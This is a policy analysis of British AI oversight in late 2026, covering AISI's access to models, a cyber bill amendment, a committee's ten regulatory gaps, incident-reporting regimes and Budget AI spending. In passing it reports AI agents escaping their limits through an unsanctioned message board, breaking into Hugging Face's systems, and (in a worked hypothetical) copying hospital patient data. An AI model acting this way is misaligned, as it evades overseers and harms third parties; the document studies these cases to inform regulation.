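On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House said it made the request "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

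The security reason makes some sense. If a model can find holes in American government software, Washington would want to patch them before more people, even allies, get access to the model. But Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, which sounds more like an objection in principle than a concern about timing.

The companies did not object. After the request, Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) ("The US gave way to Britain and allowed it to receive AI models for checking"), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Anthropic had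 therefore held back at least one model before the request became public. That same month, its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down.

The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report in the Telegraph on 11 October that American developers could once again give Britain early access. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

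The interruption lasted 17 days. Companies often allow only a short time for outside testing before a launch, so a gap of two or three weeks can leave AISI no chance to examine a model in advance. The timing was also poor, because AISI had just become able to resume most of its own testing after the August incident. More importantly, Britain had treated access as a matter between itself and the companies, but Washington was able to halt it with a request, and it did not need a law either.

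### Is AISI too close to the companies?

AISI depends on the goodwill of the firms it examines. That alone would make critics uneasy, but it also has other ties to them. The heads of three of the firms were present when the idea for AISI took shape. Its early recruits included leaders from DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to work at OpenAI. Two of the firms it tests, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also helping to equip the government's planned biological laboratory. A tester in this position might soften a finding about one model, without being asked, to protect its access to the next.

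Matt Clifford, Sunak's former representative for the Bletchley summit, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. In her September letter, Onwurah asked Narayan what assessment of conflicts of interest the government had made before agreeing to this, and how it would prevent commercially valuable information from being shared. ARIA does not test models, so the case is not evidence against AISI. But people move easily between the government's AI bodies and the companies, and the public could reasonably wonder whose interests they serve.

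AISI's published work is the best evidence that it has not been captured by the companies whose models it tests. A captured institute would probably not have announced that OpenAI's new model was more prone to unauthorised attacks than its predecessors, or publicly investigated what an Anthropic model did during a test. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a bleaker letter at the end of November, saying they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". Nobody outside AISI can check whether it has kept quiet about other findings, and such suspicion is unavoidable when companies give access voluntarily.

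Pressure for firmer arrangements has grown. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access second among its ten gaps. It also wants safety evidence before release and independent checks on companies' claims. The governor of the Bank of England has called for more rigorous testing before release, and the Bank flagged risks from frontier AI models in the last week of November. This matters to a central bank because many banks use the same software, so a flaw that an AI system finds in one of them may exist in all of them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation get louder.

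The usual argument against compulsion is that AISI could lose both access and talent. A company under a legal duty may supply exactly what the law requires, through its lawyers, and stop the informal cooperation that lets AISI see things like internal monitors. It could also launch later in Britain, or not at all. AISI attracts people who could earn far more elsewhere, presumably because the research is interesting and they get to see models early. Fewer of them might join if the job involved mostly compliance paperwork.

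The access argument for voluntary testing is weaker than it was before September, because the voluntary approach did not protect access when it was needed. A British law might not have done so either. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between a legal duty in Britain and a request from the US president, and they would fairly clearly have feared defying the president more. A legal right would help most when a company is merely reluctant. The worry about talent seems more serious, but Britain could address it by giving the legal powers to a separate regulator and leaving AISI to do the science. It already does something similar in cyber security, where the NCSC advises and other bodies enforce the rules.

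### The priorities of 12 October

The summer's incidents had shown that testing a finished model comes too late for some risks. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which accompanied Narayan's speech at Imperial, starts from this point. AISI argues that progress in recent months has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. It asks developers and others to help it work out new practices and controls, and identifies those it considers most urgent. This work supports a broader government commitment to principles and standards under which companies develop the most capable systems securely and "with appropriate transparency".

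AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", but it hopes that agreed good practice could later inform formal technical standards. A standard would describe what careful companies do precisely enough for an outsider to check, and a law or government contract could then require companies to meet it. AISI's statement is therefore a first step towards rules that others could eventually enforce.

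Formal standards often take years to agree, and AISI's letter to Burnham suggests that there may not be that much time. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies are already using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only "once it is already under way". Leung said in May that the speed of the technology relative to the institutions that have to respond kept her up at night. The Prime Minister's Office has at least set a tight deadline, with AISI due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

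Even a good standard would need somebody to check that companies follow it. The government has promised support for AI verification, a young field that develops ways to confirm companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems. Until such methods exist, AISI will mostly rely on what developers choose to show it.

### What £120 million can buy

The extra money exceeds the government's entire initial funding for this work in 2023, and AISI could certainly use it. If each technical expert costs about £200,000 a year, including support and equipment, £30 million would employ fifty more for three years. Much of the rest could go on compute. AISI's own research shows that testers who use too little compute will underestimate what agents can do, and the bill rises as agents work on longer tasks. Secure test environments with live monitoring are also expensive, but AISI can hardly do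 without them after August.

Money may also reduce AISI's dependence on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, with Inspect, its free testing software, which institutes in several other countries already use. They also want it to lead research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. This work would keep AISI useful even if American companies stopped sending it models. But they warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly, and that risk grows with every new task ministers give it. On 30 November Burnham gave it another by opening its expertise to other countries.

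No budget would have reversed the White House's request in September. Money also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, which is a political decision Britain has not yet made, or supply safety techniques that scientists have not yet invented. Even with more money, if a company gives AISI a week with a model before launch, a bigger team can run more tests at once but still has only a few days to work out what a surprising result means.

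## The legal powers being considered

In October 2026 Britain had no law written for frontier AI, so existing regulators applied the general law to it. The Information Commissioner, for example, dealt with misuse of personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority dealt with banks and insurers. The rules that apply to an AI agent depend on what it does, where it operates and who uses it, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026).

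These arrangements affect the organisations that use AI much more than the companies that build it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The committee also found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, so a hospital, for example, could be held liable for a fault that only the developer could have found.

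Criminal law has a gap too. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to a computer, but the prosecution must prove that a person intended to get in and knew they had no permission. When an AI agent acts against its operators' wishes and breaks into a server, there may be no such person.

Labour had promised to go further in its 2024 manifesto, which offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim without naming a bill. In 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, at first to stay in step with the Trump administration and later to prepare a wider one that would also cover copyright. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained that the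 government was legislating on cyber security but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety", for fear of impeding growth. So when ministers wanted powers over AI that autumn, the most convenient way to get them was to use a cyber security bill already most of the way through Parliament.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018. These apply to operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers. The operators must keep their computer systems secure and report serious disruptions. The regime was never meant to be broad, and the government told Parliament "we regulate only where we must" in a debate on the bill reproduced by Westminster Brief.

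The bill would add data centres and companies that can remotely switch large amounts of electricity demand on or off, according to *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026), a briefing from BCS, the professional body for computing. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) also lists managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, and critical suppliers, companies on which an essential service depends so heavily that an attack on them could bring that service down.

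The critical supplier category matters most for AI. The government wanted it to cover companies like Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. Criminals attacked Synnovis in June 2024, and the hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. The NIS Regulations covered the hospitals but not Synnovis.

Under the present regulations an operator has 72 hours to report an incident. The bill as introduced would require a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. It would also raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

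Ministers announced the bill in the King's Speech of July 2024 and set out their plans the following spring in the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement Command Paper* (2025). They introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It reached the Lords on 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and by late October peers were at the last stage at which they normally make substantial changes.

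The government had started adding to the bill before the AI announcements. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, reported in August that the additions might include a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. Such a ban would be much easier to enforce than an order to a foreign company, because it would apply to the buyer, such as a British water company, which cannot ignore a British regulator.

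### What ministers announced on 12 October

On the day of his Imperial speech, Narayan gave Parliament a written statement about the government's plans. Most of it described ideas the government was still considering.

Ministers were "considering" how to strengthen the cyber rules for essential services against AI-driven attacks and loss of control. Those rules place duties on operators such as hospitals and utilities, and the bill would extend them to the operators' critical suppliers once it became law. A frontier developer would have duties only if a regulator designated it a critical supplier or the government widened the rules. The statement did not say what would trigger a duty.

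The government would also study how companies or operators might identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and how someone could review them afterwards so that others learned from them. In aviation, pilots have reported near-collisions for decades, so investigators can learn from them without waiting for a crash. But near misses are easier to recognise in aviation, because the distance between two aircraft can be measured. An AI agent may try to get past a security barrier thousands of times in a test. Reporting every attempt would overwhelm the authorities, while reporting only the successful ones would exclude near misses.

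Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks made a similar point in Muncaster's (2026) *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. She said the success of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the law defined an incident. Ministers had not settled any of these. She added that reporting had to come with live monitoring of what agents do, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Her company sells monitoring tools and so has an interest in this argument, but the months that passed before Australia heard about its own case support it.

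The plans for responding to incidents were somewhat firmer. Narayan confirmed that work had begun with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on what government should do when AI agents cause serious harm. This commits officials to prepare but puts no duty on developers. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The people best placed to stop the agent might be its developer's engineers in California, and a British plan would then depend on them responding.

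Verification was the vaguest of the four. The government would "explore" how British hardware expertise could help outsiders check companies' claims about their AI systems. A chip could in principle keep a tamper-proof record of how much computing a training run used, so an inspector could confirm a company's figures without seeing the model. The plans would not require anyone to install such a chip. The Cabinet Office promised more detail in the coming months.

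Ministers had clearly decided on only one measure, which concerned the government's own computers. Two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension. He could move quickly because he needed no new law or agreement from anyone outside government.

### The new clause

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the bill that would help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

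*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article on the opinion site UnHerd, presents the amendment as much bigger. Smith reported that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. A developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. The same could apply to the developer of an open-weight model on which someone else had built a product.

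Both accounts can be accurate, because Telecompaper relays the power's stated purpose while Smith describes how far it could stretch. An enabling clause lets ministers make detailed rules later through secondary legislation, which Parliament can accept or reject but rarely amends. Ministers had not yet written the regulations that would determine how much of the power they used.

Smith's complaint is fair, because the clause gets little scrutiny for a first power over frontier AI developers. The government added it at the end of the bill's passage, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to debate it. MPs had finished their main work on the bill in June, before the summer's incidents. A clause added in the Lords goes back to the Commons, but debates at that stage are usually short.

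Narayan played down the "lever of regulation" on the BBC four days after his government had tabled this clause. Koopman reported that day that ministers were still only considering compulsory reporting and testing. The government probably wanted to have the powers before deciding whether to use them. That would explain why the minister spoke more strongly about tycoons than about law.

Even if the clause passed without trouble, it would have placed no new duty on developers by early December 2026, because ministers still had to consult and then write the regulations. The supplier route also has practical weaknesses. A water company may not know which model runs inside the software it buys. A Chinese laboratory that posts its model weights online has no contract with the British companies that use them, and Britain has little leverage over it.

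### What the Commons committee recommends

The business committee's inquiry opened on 13 October, the day after the Imperial speech. MPs heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Liam Byrne, the chair, said Parliament could not allow AI companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

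The report followed five weeks later, on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps in British arrangements, some of which have come up already. In plain words they are:

1. Britain has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No law gives the state access to a model.
3. Nobody independent verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal use before release are too weak.
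5. Developers need not produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.
6. Developers need not report incidents.
7. No authority can restrict or halt a deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold someone liable and get redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee was right to begin with thresholds, because several of the other powers depend on them. An authority needs a threshold to decide when to halt a deployment, and a developer that has to prove its model safe needs one to know what would count as proof. Without a threshold, each decision would be left to an official's judgement, and a company could challenge it in court as arbitrary.

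Of the ten powers, controls on training and internal use are the most directly relevant to the incidents of 2026, but they are also the most intrusive, because someone would have to monitor what a company does on its own premises.

Compulsory reporting and legal access to models still appear in the list, although the government had tabled its clause a month earlier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee may have thought that a power to make rules does not fill a gap until somebody makes them. That would be a reasonable view, given what happened to the AI bill.

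The committee makes recommendations on each gap and sets out five approaches that it thinks Britain may need to combine. These are targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for using models to do harm, and international cooperation leading to a convention on AI safety. It asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

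The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the domestic proposals. Since 1974, British employers have had a similar duty to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable, and the law does not try to list every dangerous machine. A general duty copes well with new technology because it applies to hazards that nobody foresaw. But companies find out exactly what it requires only when a regulator or a court tells them. Inspectors and judges had decades of factory accidents to draw on, whereas an AI duty would start with a handful of incidents and no agreed idea of good practice, so companies would probably face high legal bills and unpredictable decisions in the first few years.

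In September, the human rights committee had also wanted to move duties from the users of AI towards its developers, though its concerns were discrimination and privacy rather than catastrophe. It thought the law did not target the people who create and shape AI systems, and wanted responsibility to sit with those best able to prevent the harm.

The government normally responds to a select committee's report within two months, so its response to *Guardrails for growth* was not due until mid-January 2027. Ministers do not have to accept any of the report's recommendations.

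### Reporting duties abroad

Other jurisdictions have already put reporting duties on developers. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The European Union's AI Act has required reports since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2026.

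| | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue over $500 million | "Critical safety incidents", a category close to California's | 72 hours |
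| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but the definition of an incident matters more. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which set off the British debate, injured nobody. According to the letter from Chi Onwurah published by the House of Commons, the OpenAI agents had escaped their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. That might count as deceiving the developer, but California's rule excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit it and also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could plausibly argue that the break-in was not reportable. The EU's code is more useful here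 because it lists serious cyber security breaches separately, with a five-day deadline.

Britain could easily copy either deadline, but it would benefit more from a definition that covers unauthorised access to someone else's systems, whether or not anyone is harmed.

### A worked example

Suppose an American developer finds in its logs that one of its agents broke into the systems of a company that runs blood tests for a British hospital. This happened two weeks earlier, during an internal test. The agent copied files with some patients' names and results but damaged nothing. The blood-testing company has not noticed, and it does not use any of the developer's products.

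Under present law the developer has no AI-specific duty to tell anyone in Britain. Data protection law might apply to it, on the argument that it now holds British patients' data, but its lawyers would have decent grounds for disputing this. The blood-testing company cannot report a breach it doesn't know about, so if the developer keeps quiet, quite possibly nobody in Britain will ever find out. If the developer chooses to tell the company that Monday, the company must tell the hospital without undue delay. The hospital then has 72 hours to notify the Information Commissioner, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. As the consultancy Kroll's *Regulatory Cliff Edge* points out, the 72 hours start only when an organisation becomes aware of the breach, which may be days or weeks after it happened. The NIS Regulations add no duty to report, because care at the hospital was never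 interrupted.

The bill would help once the blood-testing company knew of the theft, which would still depend on the developer's call on Monday. If a regulator had designated the company as a critical supplier, and the theft counted as significant, the company would have to give a first warning by Tuesday morning and a full report by Thursday morning. The regulator and the NCSC would both learn of the theft, whereas present law might involve only the Information Commissioner.

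It is unclear whether ministers' further plans would compel that call. According to Smith, the new clause covers a developer because an essential service uses its model. In this example, the developer supplies nothing to the hospital or the blood-testing company; its agent broke in. Unless the regulations reach further, the developer's duty to report might depend on whether an unrelated British power company was a customer, which would be an odd basis for a safety rule. The government had also not set a deadline for reporting AI incidents.

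The committee's proposal deals with the problem most directly. If reporting is compulsory for developers, the duty falls on the only party that knows about the incident, and the reporting period starts on Monday. The summary of *Guardrails for growth* does not specify how many hours developers would have. Under New York's 72-hour limit, the British authorities would hear by Thursday morning, but under California's 15-day limit they could wait until the Tuesday two weeks later. If Britain adopted the committee's controls on internal testing, the developer might also have to explain why an agent under test could reach a hospital supplier. The blood-testing company, which did nothing to invite the agent in, would have a better chance of recovering its costs.

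Any such duty would still depend on a developer in California obeying British law, and a small laboratory with no British customers or staff might not comply.

### Legislating now or waiting

Some people want to wait before legislating because they think any rule written now will be wrong, not because they think AI is safe. A minister told a parliamentary committee that "static forms of regulation" might not be best adapted to where AI was going, and preferred a more dynamic approach. Parliament could easily require a safety test that is obsolete by the time the law takes effect. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), shows that specialists disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

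Smith argues instead that Britain needs quick access to foreign models, partly for defence, because it has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. In the week Smith wrote, someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs 70% of websites. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

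Those figures seem to me to support the opposite conclusion, at least in part. A frontier AI law cannot have caused Britain's 7%, because Britain had no such law at the time. The EU, which does have one, had a figure four percentage points higher, and data protection and competition rules may explain some of that difference. A late model is a real problem for a hospital trying to patch its systems. But the evidence suggests that regulation causes modest delays, and a duty to report incidents after they happen gives a company little reason to delay a launch.

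The case for acting now rests heavily on how long British laws take to pass. The cyber bill was still in the Lords 27 months after the King's Speech that announced it. If ministers began a frontier AI bill at the end of October 2026 and it moved at the same speed, it would still be in the Lords in January 2029, with a general election due that summer at the latest. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. If that continued for 27 months, the length would increase about fortyfold. The trend may not last, but a government that waits until the danger is obvious should expect its law to take more than two years to arrive.

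The Conservatives designed the present reliance on existing regulators in 2023, while in government, but by early 2024 they accepted that legislation would eventually be necessary. In their 2024 manifestos, the Liberal Democrats called for a regulatory framework across all sectors and the Greens called for a precautionary approach. *Guardrails for growth* comes from a committee of seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, which is some evidence that concern crosses party lines. The government has not always welcomed additions to its bill. On 16 June MPs rejected, by 255 votes to 77, an amendment that would have required a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

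Industry is divided mainly over how strict the rules should be. Baker praised the focus on incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to what, wanted ministers to consider kill switches in the bill, saying that everyone wants a "big red button" for rogue agents. In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that some peers had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

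A shutdown power needs much more preparation than a reporting duty. A reporting duty would cost little and would not require anyone to decide how dangerous is too dangerous. It would also give officials the information they need to write better rules later, so waiting for more knowledge is a weak reason to delay it. With a shutdown power, Britain could order a data centre on its own soil to stop running a model, or tell hospitals to disconnect from one, but it could not switch off a server in Texas or recall weights that people have downloaded. Disconnecting a model could also harm patients if hospitals had come to rely on it. Before ministers take a shutdown power, they need to know which services would fail when they used it.

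## What the Budget spends on AI

Spending was the government's quickest way to act on its worries about AI, because a Chancellor can pay for a laboratory without first persuading a company in California to accept a new legal duty. Healey put most of the money into defence. The table lists the items HM Treasury announced on 24 October 2026, then two more from Budget day, 28 October.

| Line | £ million | Timing and newness |
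|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | New; £100m for a laboratory, £65m for disease surveillance and treatments |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | On top of £240m from 2025 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | 70 | New |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Includes a £25m fund for British companies |
| **Four security lines** | **415** | |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | On top of £500m |
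| Sovereign AI's research procurement scheme | 60 | No stated period |
| Local AI partnerships with mayors | 30 | No stated period |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Over three years |
| UK Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 | New |
| AI challenge prize | 15 | No stated period |
| **All lines of 24 October** | **621** | |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | New on Budget day |
| Cyber security of hospitals, schools and councils | 24 | Added on Budget day |
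| **Both announcements** | **685** | |
| Research on AI and jobs | 10 a year | No stated end; not in the totals |
| AI cyber security centre in Manchester | No separate sum | New |

The £621 million total comes from EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The government did not present it as an official figure, but it is consistent with the "more than £600 million" in most early reports. The four security lines make up 67% of the total.

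On Budget day Koopman put the package at more than £700 million. The two additions account for most of the increase but bring the total to only £685 million. The most likely missing item is the research on jobs, which at £10 million a year for three years would bring the total to £715 million. This inference fails if the £10 million a year already includes the AI Economics Institute's funding of nearly £8 million a year. With the Budget-day additions, security accounts for £479 million, or 70% of the £685 million.

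### How long the money lasts and how much is new

The Treasury did not say how many years any of the four security lines covers. AISI would struggle to hire fast enough to spend £120 million in one year, but over ten years the same sum would be a modest top-up. Departments' existing day-to-day budgets run to the spring of 2029, so a reasonable guess is three financial years, including the current one. The security lines would then total about £138 million a year, including £40 million for AISI.

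Three years of funding would be short for a new laboratory, because good scientists are reluctant to leave secure jobs without a longer commitment. The government will decide on later funding in the next spending review.

Some of the money adds to existing programmes. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government allocated £240 million to AISI in 2025, so the new money is half as much again. According to the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, already had £500 million. The Budget gives it 12% more. The AI Economics Institute also existed before the Budget. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, an earlier press release, describes plans to open the institute to cooperation with other G7 countries.

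The Treasury calls the money for AISI and the fund "additional". This means that both get more, but total government spending may not rise, because a Chancellor can pay for one programme by cutting another. The Treasury promises in its Budget document that all policy in the Budget is "fully funded over the forecast", which runs to 2031-32. That commitment makes it less likely that the promise of extra money is empty, but it would also hold if the money had come out of other science budgets.

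These sums are small for a national budget. The Treasury's Budget-day summary includes a £100 energy payment for up to 20 million households in England, which could cost £2 billion, or about three times the AI package. The government also expects to pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest than it forecast in the spring, which is equivalent to the AI package every 18 days.

### The biosecurity laboratory

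The AI Biosecurity Lab gets £100 million, more than any other new body in the package. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives it two first tasks, which are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office describes aims more than methods, but systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. Public health staff collect samples from patients, farm animals or sewage, and machines read the genetic material in them.
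2. Software compares the results with known viruses and bacteria. It flags anything that is unfamiliar, is spreading unusually fast or looks as though somebody engineered it.
3. Scientists check the alert, usually by testing more samples.
4. If the threat is real, a public agency decides what to do, such as warning doctors or restricting the movement of animals.
5. Researchers use AI models to suggest which part of the germ a vaccine or drug should attack, then make the best candidates and test them.
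6. The medicines regulator decides whether the product is safe and effective enough to use.

The laboratory would mostly improve steps 2 and 5. Other bodies do much of the rest, including the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the military's science laboratory, all part of the wider initiative. So a good detection tool will achieve little unless those agencies collect enough samples and can respond to what it finds. The initiative's other £65 million is for surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens.

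False alarms will be a serious problem at step 2. Suppose the software screens 1,000 samples a day and wrongly flags 1% of them. Scientists would face ten false alarms a day, while a real threat might appear once in several years. They would soon stop taking alerts seriously. AI could help by ruling out most false alarms before a person sees them, provided it does not also rule out a real threat.

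Covid-19 gives reason for some caution about step 5. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Britain did not approve its first Covid vaccine, Pfizer's, until December. Testing and manufacture took up nearly all of the time between, so faster design would have saved very little time. AI should help more with diseases for which nobody yet knows a good target, and it may also make trials quicker to plan and analyse.

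The laboratory will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes philanthropists will add to its funds. Independence should let it hire faster and pay better than a government department. But Parliament usually finds it harder to scrutinise a body outside government, and this one will handle unusually sensitive knowledge, since much of what helps a scientist stop a pathogen could also help someone else make it more dangerous.

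### Model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

A model credit is a prepaid allowance for using a company's AI models. Companies normally charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average, and subtract the cost of each job from the customer's balance. The laboratory could use credits to have a model read every published paper on a virus or to run hundreds of agents on a problem overnight, but not to pay staff or buy equipment.

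OpenAI promised £100 million in compute and model credits. Anthropic promised up to £100 million, including credits, technical support and access to its models. The Cabinet Office adds both to the government's £100 million and says the laboratory has up to £300 million in backing.

That total is misleading. A company sets the price of its own credits, and an extra hour of use normally costs it less than it charges, so a gift of £100 million may cost the giver much less. It may also be worth less than £100 million to the laboratory, which would probably have spent some of the money on other things if it had received cash. (A £50 gift card for one shop is worth a bit less than £50 to most people, for the same reason.)

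The companies also promised "trusted access", which may matter more than the credits. AI companies restrict their public models' answers about dangerous pathogens in case a customer wants to make a weapon, but this can also block legitimate research. Under trusted access, a company gives vetted users fuller use of its most capable models, which the laboratory could not easily buy.

The credits probably deepen Britain's reliance on the two companies. If the laboratory spread its public money and credits evenly over four years, it would have £25 million a year in cash and £50 million a year in AI use. When the credits ran out, it would need twice its annual cash budget to keep using AI at the same rate, though prices may fall a lot by then. The laboratory would also have designed its software around particular models and checked that their alerts were reliable, and it would have to repeat much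 of that work if it switched to other models.

The two companies also cannot be sure of keeping their promises. In September they held back new models from AISI at the White House's request, and the American government could make a similar request about the laboratory. Having two suppliers protects the laboratory if one raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but much less if the American government intervenes, because both are American. Google DeepMind, another partner, also has an American owner, and the Cabinet Office says only that it "will look to provide" access to its models. Basecamp Research, the British partner, is supplying specialised biological models, which could do only some of the work of the general-purpose ones.

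The gifts give the minister another reason to stay on good terms with the people he called oligarchs, since he would otherwise have to think about replacing £50 million a year of free AI. They create less of a conflict of interest than they would at AISI, because the laboratory will not test or regulate AI companies.

In the government's short published case for accepting the credits, the Treasury calls them "a vote of confidence" in British leadership on AI talent and biological threats. A better argument is that Britain has no general-purpose model of comparable ability. If the laboratory refused American models on principle, it would have weaker tools for fighting new diseases, while anyone planning an attack would have no such objection to using them. The credits also leave more of the public money for scientists and equipment.

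On balance, the credits look worth taking, as long as the laboratory can manage without them. It could keep its own copies of all its data, write software that works with more than one company's models, and regularly test an open-weight model as a fallback. The government should also publish the terms, because the Cabinet Office's announcement does not cover when the credits expire, who owns discoveries made with them or whether the companies can end the arrangement early.

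### The two cyber programmes

The £70 million NERV Centre would look for weaknesses before attackers find them. The Treasury describes the centre in one sentence, but the general method is well known. A scanner lists an organisation's internet-connected computers and the software they run. AI tools then check that software for known flaws and, where they can read its code, search for new ones. They also try to identify which flaws an intruder could exploit in practice. Someone then warns the owner, who has to install a fix.

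AI is already good at finding software flaws, as the government's pilot schemes in its own departments showed. Narayan told the BBC that AI had uncovered 500 previously unknown flaws in public-sector systems, according to Stan (2026) in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. Such flaws are particularly dangerous because the software's maker has not yet written a fix. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister described critical flaws that human experts and automated tools had missed for over two decades.

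The repairs are likely to be the bottleneck. A hospital may run a scanner on old software that its maker no longer updates, and be unable to switch it off for a week while engineers look for a fix. A small council may have nobody free to read the warning. Galbraith (2026), in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, similarly argues that success depends on execution and not just technology.

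The Budget seems unbalanced between finding flaws and fixing them. The centre that finds flaws gets nearly three times as much as the £24 million for improving cyber security across hospitals, schools and local authorities. If England's roughly 24,000 schools received all of that £24 million, each would get about £1,000. Public bodies have other money for IT. But if the centre finds flaws faster than their owners can fix them, it will mainly produce a growing list of ways to attack Britain, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

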